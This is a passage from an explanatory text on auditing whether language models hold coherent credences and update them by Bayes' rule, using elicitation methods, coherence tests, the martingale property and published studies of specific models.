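A third method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. The result depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours more likely tokens. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most likely token, so a probability of 0.51 for "Yes" produces "Yes" every time. At 0.7, a common setting, a probability of 0.6 becomes a frequency of about 0.64. The number of samples also matters, since 30 identical answers are compatible with any frequency above about 0.9.

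Even when a model gives the same answer in every sample, that frequency can be a poor guide to its credence. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) selected 995 factual questions that the model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When misleading context was added, accuracy fell to 33.8%. In one case, the model had always named the right mathematician as a past vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, but it switched to another when told that its peers favoured him. The model may have treated the context as very strong evidence, or its credence may never have been close to 1, since a model that always gives its best guess will repeat that guess however low its credence.

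Finally, the auditor can give the system a choice and infer its credence from what it picks. Suppose that treating a well costs $30 and leaving lead in it does $100 of harm. An owner who minimises expected cost will treat the well if her credence in lead is above 0.3. The auditor can find her credence by varying the price of treatment until her choice changes. This method measures the credence the system acts on, but it requires knowing how the system values the outcomes. If the owner puts the harm at $150, she will pay the $30 at any credence above 0.2, and an auditor who assumes $100 will overestimate her credence.

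Economists can test choices for consistency without knowing what the chooser wants. They use the axioms of revealed preference theory, which describe the choices that stable preferences produce. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5's choices from a range of budgets showed high but imperfect compliance with these axioms.

### The minimum requirement

Whichever method the auditor uses, the readings should obey the probability axioms, because otherwise Bayes' rule has no definite prior. Suppose a system gives 0.3 to lead and 0.8 to no lead. The auditor could trust the first number, trust the second, or use the ratio between them. After a red strip with a likelihood ratio of 4, these choices give reference posteriors of 0.63, 0.5 and 0.6, so the same response could count as over-updating or under-updating.

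A Dutch book can expose this kind of incoherence at a single time. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives an example in which an agent assigns credences of 0.6 and 0.5 to two events, exactly one of which will happen. A bookmaker sells the agent a ticket on each event that pays 1 if the event happens, at prices equal to those credences. The agent pays 1.1 and gets back exactly 1, for a sure loss of 0.1. If the credences had summed to 0.9, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from the agent instead. Such a book exists exactly when the credences violate the probability axioms.

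Some incoherence may come from how the system reports its credences. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models, including GPT-4, for the probabilities of events in 2025 and of their combinations. For any events A and B, the following should hold:

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The models' answers deviated from this and similar identities in much the same pattern as people's. Larger models came closer, but none was fully coherent. Zhu and Griffiths propose that each answer mixes a coherent underlying probability with a general prior, which pulls the answer towards 0.5.

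Suppose a system reports 0.8 times its underlying probability plus 0.1. Its reported probabilities for an event and its negation still sum to 1, so a test of negations alone would not detect the distortion, but its reported probabilities for three mutually exclusive and exhaustive events sum to 1.1. The distortion also affects an audit of updating. If the system's underlying credence in lead moves correctly from 0.2 to 0.5, its reports move from 0.26 to 0.5. The auditor, starting from 0.26, expects 0.58 and wrongly records under-updating.

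### Separate conversations and a single dialogue

Filbry and colleagues tested three models on forecasting questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark about future events. They built 30 scenarios, ten for each of three requirements. An event and its complement must have probabilities that sum to 1. As a threshold gets harder to reach, the probability of reaching it must not rise. And two wordings of the same event must get the same probability. These are some of the answers from separate conversations:

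| Model | First question | Related question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election: 50% | Someone who is not a Democrat wins: 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026: 60% | Russia controls at least 75%: 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Conflict between India and Pakistan kills at least 1,000 people before 2027: 3% | The death toll reaches four figures: 10% |
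| Gemma-4-31B | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026: 15% | China does not: 80% |

When the models answered related questions in separate conversations, they violated the requirements in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and requirement. The rates fell sharply for Gemini 2.5 Pro (to 10% of the scenarios), Gemma-4-31B (to one of the 30) and Qwen-2.5-32B when each model answered the questions in a single conversation. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply elementary probability rules but lack a common representation that persists across conversations.

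The figure for separate conversations probably overstates the problem. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation as a violation and sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, so a model could fail just by giving 30% and then 31% to the same question. At least one pair of wordings also isn't quite equivalent. Qwen-2.5-32B gave 70% to courts blocking a set of postal-voting restrictions and 60% to courts striking them down, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. But some of the other gaps, such as 3% against 10%, are too large to dismiss as rounding.

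The low rates within a dialogue are also weaker evidence than they look. The model can read its first answer when it gives the second, so it can subtract 50% from 100% without having a settled view. If the first answer had been 40%, the second might just as easily have been 60%.

A model may therefore have no single prior, but a different one for each prompt or even each conversation. If an auditor asks for the prior and posterior in the same conversation, both have the same starting point, but the model can use its stated prior to calculate the posterior that the auditor expects. Asking in separate conversations prevents this, but the posterior may then come from a different prior than the one the auditor measured.

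Averaging over many conversations helps only if the auditor averages log odds rather than probabilities. Suppose a model starts half of its conversations with a credence of 0.1 in lead and half with 0.3, and conditionalises perfectly on a red strip in all of them. Its credences rise to 0.31 and 0.63, which average 0.47. An auditor who starts from the average prior of 0.2 would expect 0.5, and so would wrongly record slight under-updating. Averaging log odds avoids this error because the strip adds the same amount to them in every conversation.

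### How the reading changes the result

The method of elicitation can bias readings as well as add noise, so repetition may not bring different methods into agreement. Li and colleagues found that two readings of the same model can err in opposite directions. They used 160 short texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied, such as whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, they asked whether it applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of probabilities that should each sum to 1. They compared two readings of Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text.

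| Reading | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average of the sum minus 1 | Pairs with "yes" to both | Pairs with "no" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | +0.054 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 0.293 | −0.264 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probability | 0.122 | +0.054 | 47 | 10 |

Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities tend to reject both a statement and its negation. For the label "entailment", they averaged 0.11 that the label applied and 0.42 that it did not. The probabilities the model states in its answers instead lean slightly towards accepting both. The weights and questions were the same, so at least some of the incoherence comes from the method used to read the credences and not from any underlying judgement.

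Jev came closest to coherence but still made systematic errors. Li and colleagues repeated every question to Jev and estimated that random variation alone would produce an average distance from coherence of 0.013, about a fifth of what they observed. Jev's probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average, but when the complement of a label was "one of the other two", the probabilities of the label and its complement summed to almost exactly 1 on average. A pull towards 0.5 would produce both results. Putting all ten questions about a text into one request didn't make Jev more coherent, which suggests that asking questions together may not help unless the model can use its earlier answers.

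The law of total probability tests something closer to updating. Like conditionalisation, it requires the prior to be an average of the possible posteriors, each weighted by the system's own credence in the evidence that would lead to it.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, ran this test on medical diagnosis. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition, the same probability given a further detail about the patient, and the probability of each value of that detail. As a baseline, they trained a conventional statistical model on the true probabilities. The language models' answers were typically much less consistent than the baseline's, and no model was reliably the best.

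### Whether stated credences explain choices

The study by Yamin and colleagues, also circulated as *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, mainly examined whether a model's stated probabilities could be the ones it acts on. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning on four diagnostic tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. In one conversation, a model stated the probability that a patient had the condition. In another, with the same facts, it chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

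The auditor can run the tests without knowing how the model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm. Suppose a model outputs a probability of 0.3 for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom have the condition. If 0.3 is the credence it acts on, it should diagnose the condition at the same rate in sick and healthy patients, because it has no information that separates them. If it diagnoses the condition in 20 of the 30 sick patients and 10 of the 70 healthy ones, its choices reflect information that the 0.3 leaves out.

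All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. After controlling for the stated probability, knowing the patient's true condition improved predictions of the model's choice by 0% to 23%. In 12 of the 16, a significant improvement remained after Yamin and colleagues also controlled for the facts in the prompt. Noise in the stated probabilities could explain part of this. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers had a standard deviation of about 0.1. If a model acts on a probability of 0.3 but states anything from 0.2 to 0.4, its choices will track the truth better than any single stated probability does.

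The study also checked whether a higher stated probability made a model more likely to diagnose the condition than to rule it out. It found no significant violations in 15 of the 16 combinations. The exception was Llama 4 Scout on diabetes, where half the comparisons went the wrong way. Choices that involved deferring followed the stated probabilities less consistently. Yamin and colleagues conclude that for many models and tasks the stated probabilities come close to explaining the choices, but that each case needs to be checked separately. Passing wouldn't prove that the numbers are beliefs, since an agent that reported random numbers and acted at random would pass the test with the sick and healthy patients.

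Changes to the prompt also affected the readings. Telling models how their answers would be scored changed most models' answers no more than repeating the question did. Telling them to use Bayesian reasoning changed their answers more, by an average of 0.14 to 0.27 depending on the model. If an auditor adds that instruction only when asking for the posterior, both the instruction and the evidence may therefore change the credence.

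### When there may be nothing stable to read

A question can also create the state it is supposed to measure. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested this with a version of twenty questions. A model received ten numbers or ten named things, secretly chose one, and answered yes/no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had chosen, so that the question would not affect the main game.

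The models, released in 2024 and 2025, changed their choice at least once in nearly every game. GPT-4o's choice differed from the one on the previous turn in 23% of turns when it was choosing named things and in 43% when it was choosing numbers. Its yes/no answers never contradicted one another, so a player would not have noticed the changes. For example, a model could switch from a polar bear to a panda if all its earlier answers were true of both. The choices became stable when the prompt included the chosen item.

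A model can change its top answer without much change in its probabilities, because a tiny shift is enough to reorder items that are nearly tied. With named things, DeepSeek-v3.1 changed its answer in 38% of turns, but its probabilities over the ten items moved by only 0.09 in KL divergence, a measure that is zero when nothing has changed. With numbers, Seed-1.6 changed its answer in only 17% of turns, but its probabilities moved by 0.99. An auditor therefore learns more from the whole distribution than from the top answer.

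The game concerns an invented choice that the model has no record of, so it doesn't show that credences about the outside world are equally unstable. Training gives a model a lot of information about Nvidia's share price or the symptoms of heart disease, but none about which of ten items it picked a moment ago. The result is more relevant to audits of a system's credences about its own plans or intentions.

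### Whether the readings are beliefs

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (2024) that the incoherence is unavoidable. He claims that a next-word predictor prompted for probabilistic predictions is guaranteed to give incoherent ones, which leave it open to a Dutch book. He also claims that if it is prompted to choose between actions, its preferences are guaranteed to be intransitive. For example, it could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and a trader could then charge it a little for each swap and bring it back to where it started. Goldstein presents this as a limit in principle on whether language models can be agents with beliefs and desires.

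*Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) defines a model's credences by its internal next-token probabilities and argues that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not to others. This avoids the randomness of sampled answers, but it doesn't make the credences coherent. When Li and colleagues compared three ways of reading Qwen3.8-27B's credences, the first-token reading was the least coherent.

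An auditor can proceed without settling this dispute. Yamin and colleagues take no position on whether language models have beliefs in any deeper sense, and treat a stated probability as useful if it gives a consistent account of the model's decisions. For an audit, the reading needs to be stable when nothing relevant has changed and to predict what the system does. But the arguments for conditionalisation concern what a believer should do, so an auditor who does not claim that the reading is a belief would find it harder to call a departure from the rule irrational. The departure would still make the system harder to predict.

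A guarantee that a model is somewhat incoherent also doesn't establish how much the incoherence matters. If a model gives 0.2 to lead and 0.81 to no lead, a bookmaker can exploit it, but the ratio of those credences still gives a reference posterior of 0.497 after a red strip, close to the correct 0.5. If the model gives 0.2 and 0.51 instead, the reference posterior is 0.61.

The smaller the update an auditor wants to detect, the more stable the readings must be. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers of 3% and 10% to the two questions about India and Pakistan differ by a factor of 3.6 in odds. A red strip should change the well owner's odds by a factor of 4. An auditor who used one wording before the evidence and the other after it could mistake the change of wording for an update of nearly that size.

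## Testing whether order and self-generated data change predictions

Some tests of updating don't require knowing the system's prior or likelihoods. An auditor can shuffle the evidence and check whether the prediction changes. The auditor can also have the system generate more data, add them to the prompt and check whether the prediction shifts on average, which it shouldn't, because the generated data contain no information about the world. If the system repeatedly reports its credence in a proposition as evidence arrives, the auditor can compare how far the credence moved with how much the uncertainty fell.

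### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

A predictor treats observations as exchangeable if it gives a sequence of them the same probability in any order. Suppose a system gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss of a coin, 0.6 after a head and 0.5 after a tail. It then gives heads-then-tails a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and tails-then-heads a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it does not treat the tosses as exchangeable.

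The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved in the late 1920s that exchangeability and Bayesian learning are closely connected. Under mild conditions, a predictor treats sequences of every length as exchangeable if and only if its probabilities have this form:

P(z₁, …, zₙ) = ∫ p(z₁ | θ) × … × p(zₙ | θ) × π(θ) dθ

Here θ is a hidden parameter, such as the coin's long-run rate of heads, and π is a prior over θ. An exchangeable predictor therefore behaves as if it started with π, treated the tosses as independent given θ, and updated by Bayes' rule. The auditor does not need to know what θ or π is.

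The theorem requires exchangeability for sequences of every length. A predictor that assigns probability 0.5 each to heads-tails and tails-heads is exchangeable at length two. But no prior over coins could produce those probabilities, because they imply that the two tosses always differ, and two tosses of any one coin differ with probability at most 0.5.

A system can fail the order test and still conditionalise. A language model's token probabilities define a probability distribution over whole texts, and each prediction is a conditional probability from that distribution, so in a minimal sense the model always conditionalises on what it reads. The test checks only whether the model treats the observations as interchangeable. The auditor has to tell the system that order carries no information, and the system may still fail only because it did not treat that statement as true.

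### The martingale property

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) bases its tests on the martingale property, a consequence of exchangeability. A system with this property assigns an outcome the same probability on the next observation as on any later one, given the observations so far. If the system generates an observation from its own predictions and then predicts again, the new prediction must on average equal the old one.

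Suppose a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the coin's rate of heads sees 7 heads in 10 tosses. Her probability of heads on the next toss is (7 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 2/3. If she imagines that this toss lands heads, her next prediction is 9/13, and if she imagines tails, it is 8/13. She expects heads with a probability of 2/3, so her average prediction after one imagined toss is:

2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 26/39 = 2/3

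The system that predicts 0.5 at first, then 0.6 after a head and 0.5 after a tail, fails this test. Its average prediction rises to 0.55 after one imagined toss, although it has not seen the coin land. Falck and colleagues call such a shift an introspective hallucination, because the model changes its prediction by querying itself.

This is a version of the requirement that a conditionaliser's prior be a weighted average of its possible posteriors. The auditor may not know the weights in the general version, but here they are the system's own probabilities for the next toss.

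Every exchangeable predictor has the martingale property, but some non-exchangeable predictors have it too. Suppose a system starts by giving heads a probability of 0.5 and moves a tenth of the way towards each result, so that it goes to 0.55 after a head and 0.45 after a tail. Weighted by the system's own probabilities, its two possible next predictions average to its current one, both here and at every later step. But the system predicts 0.495 after heads-then-tails and 0.505 after tails-then-heads, so order affects its predictions in a way that the martingale test alone would not detect.

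A system that never updates passes both tests. If it always predicts 2/3, neither the order of the tosses nor imagined tosses change its prediction. In de Finetti's terms, its prior puts all its weight on a single value of θ. The auditor can detect this by checking whether its prediction changes when 3 of 10 tosses are heads instead of 7.

### Tests on coins, measurements and patients

Falck and colleagues motivate the test with a drug trial that pauses after 50 of its 100 patients. The company running the trial uses a language model to generate data for the missing 50 from the observed ones, repeats this many times, and uses the results to decide whether to continue. If the model's predictions drift as generated patients are added to its input, the estimated effect of the drug changes even though the trial has produced no new data.

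They tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three kinds of simulated data:

- Coin tosses with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads.
- Numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of −1, 0 or 1 and a variance of 1.
- Patient records in which half the patients have a fever, and the disease affects 70% of those with a fever and 30% of those without.

The researchers told the model in the prompt that the observations were independent and came from the same distribution. The model then generated a path of further observations, one at a time. For coins, the researchers usually gave it 20, 50 or 100 tosses and had it generate 200 paths, each half or twice as long as the observed sequence. The test requires that the model cannot distinguish its own tosses from the observed ones. GPT-4's interface labels which text came from the user, so the researchers moved each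 generated toss into the user's text before requesting the next.

One statistic subtracts the average of the second half of a path from the average of the first half. The result should be close to zero if predictions don't drift. Another checks whether a toss is as closely associated with the next toss as with one several steps later. A system that tends to repeat its latest toss could pass the first check but would fail this one. Falck and colleagues ran the same procedure 300 times on a Bayesian reference model to find the range that sampling noise alone would produce. This step requires a prior, but changing the prior moved the range by only about 0.0001.

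On short paths of coin tosses, most models stayed within the expected range. GPT-4 was the main exception with 50 observed tosses and 25 generated ones. On paths of 100 tosses, more models left the range. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B did worse still when they saw 100 tosses and generated 1,000, drifting continually towards heads.

Models failed on the normally distributed data even on short paths. When the mean was −1 and there were 100 observed numbers and 50 generated ones, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the martingale property. When the mean was 0, models often passed at this length. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models tested on the patient records, both deviated from the reference.

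GPT-3.5 passed on the normal data because its average did not drift, but this pass is also weak evidence of Bayesian updating. A Bayesian who accepts the stated variance of 1 must generate numbers with a variance above 1, because she is also uncertain about the mean. GPT-3.5's numbers had a variance of 0.71, so its predictions could not have come from any prior over the mean combined with the stated likelihood.

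### How much error to allow

Falck and colleagues do not expect a language model to have the martingale property exactly, since its architecture does not guarantee it. If a model has a 1% chance at each step of losing track of the task, the chance that this happens at least once is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. A very long path could therefore fail even if the model handled almost every step correctly, so Falck and colleagues limited the length of most paths and removed outlying paths before computing the statistics.

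They also worked out how large a violation could be before it mattered in practice. A small drift in the average has little effect on the estimated rate of heads. Associations between tosses need a stricter limit because they determine the variance of the posterior, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n with the number of observations n. The error must be small compared with 1/n, and their plots mark an allowance of 0.1/n, or 0.002 for 50 tosses.

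The researchers also tested whether uncertainty falls at the right rate. For each path of fair-coin tosses, they estimated the rate of heads, then measured how widely these estimates varied between paths. The spread should shrink as the model sees more real tosses. For Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly than for the Bayesian reference. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few tosses. A strong prior close to the right answer could explain this early overconfidence, but it would also make the later uncertainty too small, and GPT-3.5's was too large.

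Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The failures on short paths of normally distributed data are good evidence against it for these models, at least if the hypothesis is that they accept the stated likelihoods. The failures on long paths of coin tosses are weaker evidence, since occasional lapses could add up to the same result. But a user who lets a model extend its own data would see the drift whatever its cause. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two trained to follow instructions, generally did worst. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3 on simulated coin tosses brought it closer to the martingale property, but it still failed some of the tests.

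### Bayesian on average over orderings

In *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models are not exactly exchangeable. In an earlier version of the paper, they gave GPT-4o-mini the same coin tosses in many orders. The standard deviation of its predictions across orders was about 0.10 with 20 tosses and about 0.05 with 200.

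They argue that the auditor should measure what these differences cost instead of treating any difference as a refutation. Their measure is log loss. A forecaster who gives probability p to what actually happens loses log₂(1/p) bits, so a forecast of 0.5 costs 1 bit. The system's regret is its expected loss minus that of a Bayesian reference. Chlon and colleagues prove that regret divides into two parts:

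average regret of a single order = regret of the order-averaged prediction + gain from averaging

A system can match the Bayesian prediction on average over orders without matching it in any one order. Suppose the Bayesian prediction is 2/3, and a system predicts 0.5 when the tosses arrive in one order and 0.83 when they arrive in the other. The average of its predictions is 2/3, which has no regret, but the separate predictions have an average regret of 0.1 bits. All of this regret comes from the order.

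Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B came close to the Bayesian reference after 256 observations. Their regret was 0.020 and 0.011 bits, respectively, with two possible outcomes, and 0.039 and 0.022 bits with four. But after that many observations, simple counting gives almost the same prediction as Bayes' rule. If 179 of 256 tosses are heads, a Bayesian with a uniform prior predicts 0.698 and the raw frequency is 0.699.

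The Bayesian reference and the raw frequency differ more in small samples, and there too the models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian reference. However, the raw frequency is a weak baseline when there are few observations. After a single head, it gives heads a probability of 1, so any cautious guess will look more Bayesian.

Chlon and colleagues trace the order effects to positional encoding, which records each token's position in a transformer (the standard architecture for language models). They trained small transformers on coin tosses with and without it. Order had essentially no effect without positional encoding, but the design guaranteed this result because the network pooled its inputs in a way that ignores order. Adding positional encoding produced an order effect with a standard deviation of at most 0.002, compared with 0.10 for GPT-4o-mini on the same number of tosses.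 Positional encoding is therefore enough to produce an order effect, but the experiment does not explain why the effect is so much larger in a commercial model. Chlon and colleagues acknowledge that order effects in large models are still not fully explained.

Averaging over orders also helped on more realistic tasks. Two models answered 3,059 questions, each with between 3 and 60 passages of evidence that were rearranged within limits. Averaging reduced log loss by about 0.15 bits per token for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, but by only 0.014 bits for Llama-3.1-8B. On 1,200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it raised accuracy only from 69.8% to 70.1%. These gains are not evidence that the models are Bayesian, because for any predictor, averaging gives an expected log loss no worse than that of a randomly chosen order.

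### Whether averaging rescues an audit of one answer

A user usually gets one answer, based on one ordering of the evidence. Suppose the well owner should treat the well if the probability of lead is above 0.3, and the reference posterior is 0.35. If a system gives 0.25 for one order of her test results and 0.45 for the other, its average equals the reference, but an owner who enters her results in the first order will leave the well untreated. Each answer is 0.10 from the average, which matches the standard deviation that Chlon and colleagues measured for GPT-4o-mini with 20 tosses.

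The averaged result applies if the deployed system averages over orders. Chlon and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the averaged prediction fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of random orders, as it does for any average of independent draws. Sixteen orders therefore cut it to a quarter, but require sixteen queries per answer. An auditor can test and report on this combined system, but the report would not apply to a product that makes one query per answer. Chlon and colleagues recommend reporting both the single-order and the averaged performance.

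Averaging over different orders is also valid only when the order has no meaning. It suits a set of independent water tests but not the steps in a set of directions, because shuffling the steps changes the question. In a long conversation, the user may act on early answers before later evidence arrives, when there is not yet a complete set to shuffle.

Averaging over orders does not repair every failure of the martingale property either. The system that predicts 0.5 at first, 0.6 after a head and 0.5 after a tail fails after one imagined toss, when there is only one order to average over. Falck and colleagues shuffled the observed data before generating each path in their checks of the martingale property, so their results already averaged over order, but they still found failures.

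### Repeated answers to one question

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested the martingale property on ordinary multiple-choice questions, a more typical use of a language model than coin tosses. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B to write a sequence of answers to the same question, one per line. After each answer, they read the model's probabilities for all the options directly instead of estimating them from samples. If the model's own answers add no information, these probabilities should stay the same on average.

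Llama-3.1-8B's average probabilities drifted for roughly the first five answers, then settled. Kim and colleagues suggest that the early answers summarise the model's uncertainty, and that this summary becomes informative enough to steady its later predictions. They reduced the drift by first sampling five answers in separate, ordinary queries and putting them in the prompt. Fine-tuning the model so that its early predictions matched its later ones reduced the drift further.

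Kim and colleagues treat the settled probabilities as the model's underlying belief, but their accuracy figures make this doubtful. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% of the time when Kim and colleagues took its answer from a long sequence of repeated answers. Including five sampled answers in the prompt brought accuracy back to 78%. One possible reason for the drop is that the instructions included a sample list with varied letters, which might encourage varied answers, although Kim and colleagues report that the models used the list only for its format.

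Less drift did not always mean better calibration either. The usual measure of calibration error was 0.107 for direct answers on CommonsenseQA. It rose to 0.197 with five sampled answers in the prompt, then fell to 0.067 when Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned the model. They say that the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for valid Bayesian inference, and that a steady average does not prove that a sequence has the property.

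An average can look right even when the updating is wrong. Suppose a model gives option A a credence of 0.6 and option B 0.4, and picks its answer at random with those probabilities. If it answers A, its credence in A rises to 0.8, and if it answers B, its credence in A falls to 0.3. The average is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the model passes a test of the average. But a random choice between A and B is no evidence about which is correct, and a conditionaliser who knew she had made the choice herself would stay at 0.6. In the coin experiments, the model could not distinguish its own tosses from real ones, so changing its prediction after each toss was reasonable. When the model can identify the answers as its own, the auditor should check whether its credences move within each sequence, as well as checking the average. The Martingale Score applies a related test to credences before and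 after a model reasons.

### Movement and uncertainty in a stream of credences

In 2021, the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin proposed a test that an observer can apply to a stream of credences in one proposition without knowing what evidence produced them. The movement of a stream is the sum of the squared changes from each credence to the next. The uncertainty of a credence p is p × (1 − p), which is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. For a conditionaliser, expected movement equals expected reduction in uncertainty.

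This follows from the martingale property. If a credence moves from p to q, and the average of q is p, then the average squared change is the average of q² minus p². Uncertainty is p − p² before the move and q − q² after it. Since p and the average of q cancel, the average reduction in uncertainty is also the average of q² minus p². Adding up the steps gives the result for a whole stream.

Suppose the well owner starts with a credence of 0.2 in lead and uses two independent strips. The first turns red, which moves her to 0.5, and the second does not, which moves her back to 0.2. Her movement is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, but she ends with as much uncertainty as she started with. Taken alone, this stream looks like overreaction, although she followed Bayes' rule exactly at both steps. These are all the streams she could have had:

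| Strips | Probability | Credences | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, red | 0.16 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.180 | 0 |
| Red, not red | 0.16 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.180 | 0 |
| Not red, red | 0.16 | 0.2, 0.06, 0.2 | 0.040 | 0 |
| Not red, not red | 0.52 | 0.2, 0.06, 0.02 | 0.022 | 0.145 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.075 | 0.075 |

Movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty in the first three rows and falls well short of it in the fourth. Only the average over many streams can be evidence that the owner is not conditionalising, because mixed evidence will sometimes move any conditionaliser's beliefs back and forth.

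The weights in the table are the owner's own probabilities, but in practice the auditor collects streams from real cases, which occur at their true rates. If half the wells in the district contain lead, strips turn red more often than the owner expects, and her average movement is 0.104, while the average reduction is 0.049. She still conditionalises perfectly, but her prior is wrong. So with real streams, the test checks the updating and the accuracy of the starting credences together. Self-generated data avoid this problem because the system's own predictions determine how often each result occurs.

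A stream that ends too early can also hide under-updating. Suppose an owner uses one strip and moves only halfway to the correct posterior, to 0.35 after red and about 0.13 otherwise. These still average to 0.2, so her movement and her reduction in uncertainty are equal, at 0.011 each. If the stream continues until a laboratory settles the question and she moves to 0 or 1, her average movement is 0.139, while her uncertainty falls by the full 0.16. The shortfall in movement shows that she under-updated. An auditor should therefore prefer questions whose answers will become known, and include the final answer in the stream.

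Noise in the readings has the opposite effect. If each reading in the two-strip example had independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, about what Yamin and colleagues found in repeated answers, the noise would add 0.02 to the expected movement of each change, raising the total from 0.075 to 0.115. The expected reduction in uncertainty would stay the same, so the auditor would record overreaction in a system that conditionalises exactly. To avoid this, the auditor has to measure the noise by repeating questions and subtract its contribution first.

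## Testing updates against the system's own prior and likelihoods

To check whether a system gives evidence the weight that its own assumptions imply, an auditor has to compute a reference posterior from the system's own prior and likelihoods, obtained separately from its posterior. Tests of order and of self-generated data can't check this because they don't use the system's likelihoods. Computing the reference posterior doesn't require knowing the true probabilities, so this test suits forecasts and other questions that nobody can answer yet.

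### What the comparison can detect

Suppose a system gives a credence of 0.2 that a well contains lead. It also gives a 60% chance that a lead strip turns red if the well contains lead, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Its likelihood ratio is 2, so its reference posterior after a red strip is 0.33. If it gives 0.33, it passes. But suppose the true figures for the strip are 80% and 20%. The correct posterior from the same prior is then 0.5. This test of its updates cannot detect wrong likelihoods if the system uses them consistently.

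If the system gives 0.5 instead, it fails the test even though 0.5 is the right answer. Its four numbers are inconsistent, but the inconsistency alone doesn't show which of them are wrong. Raising the prior to 0.33, lowering the 30% to 15%, or lowering the posterior to 0.33 would each restore consistency.

Small likelihoods need particular care because a slight change in one can greatly change the ratio. If a system reports 5% for the likelihood in the denominator when its credence is closer to 10%, the likelihood ratio roughly doubles and the auditor will expect too large an update.

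### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran and colleagues ran this test on language models that had been pre-trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions. They used GPT-4o to write test material for ten categories, such as novelists. Each category had at least five members, 20 remarks that might bear on them and three openings for a conversation. Some remarks pointed to one member of the category, some to several and some to none. GPT-4o was told to use names with the same number of tokens within each category, so that a name would not get a lower probability just for being longer.

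Each comparison used two members of a category, one remark and one opening, and there were 6,460 comparisons in all. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed updates:

coefficient = Corr(log likelihood ratio, change in log odds)

A coefficient of 1 means that the observed updates lie exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against the expected ones. A coefficient of 0 means that there is no linear relationship between them. These are the results for a smaller and a larger model from each of the five families tested:

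| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Gradient | Updates in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.477 | 0.351 | 64.4% |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.595 | 0.329 | 67.9% |
| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.505 | 0.340 | 63.7% |
| Pythia | 12.0 | 0.681 | 0.396 | 73.7% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 | 0.594 | 0.295 | 70.4% |
| Falcon 3 | 10.3 | 0.688 | 0.352 | 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 | 0.658 | 0.381 | 73.8% |
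| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 0.739 | 0.457 | 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.667 | 0.390 | 74.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.743 | 0.482 | 75.8% |

Every model had a coefficient above 0, and larger models in a family almost always had higher ones. Across all models, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of model size. It also rose with scores on four of the six capability benchmarks that Imran and colleagues checked. It tended to rise during the training of four Pythia models, but not significantly, so the evidence is stronger for an effect of size than of further training. The evidence comes from only five families, though, and no model had more than 15 billion parameters. Imran and colleagues advise caution in extending the result to larger models or to models with further training.

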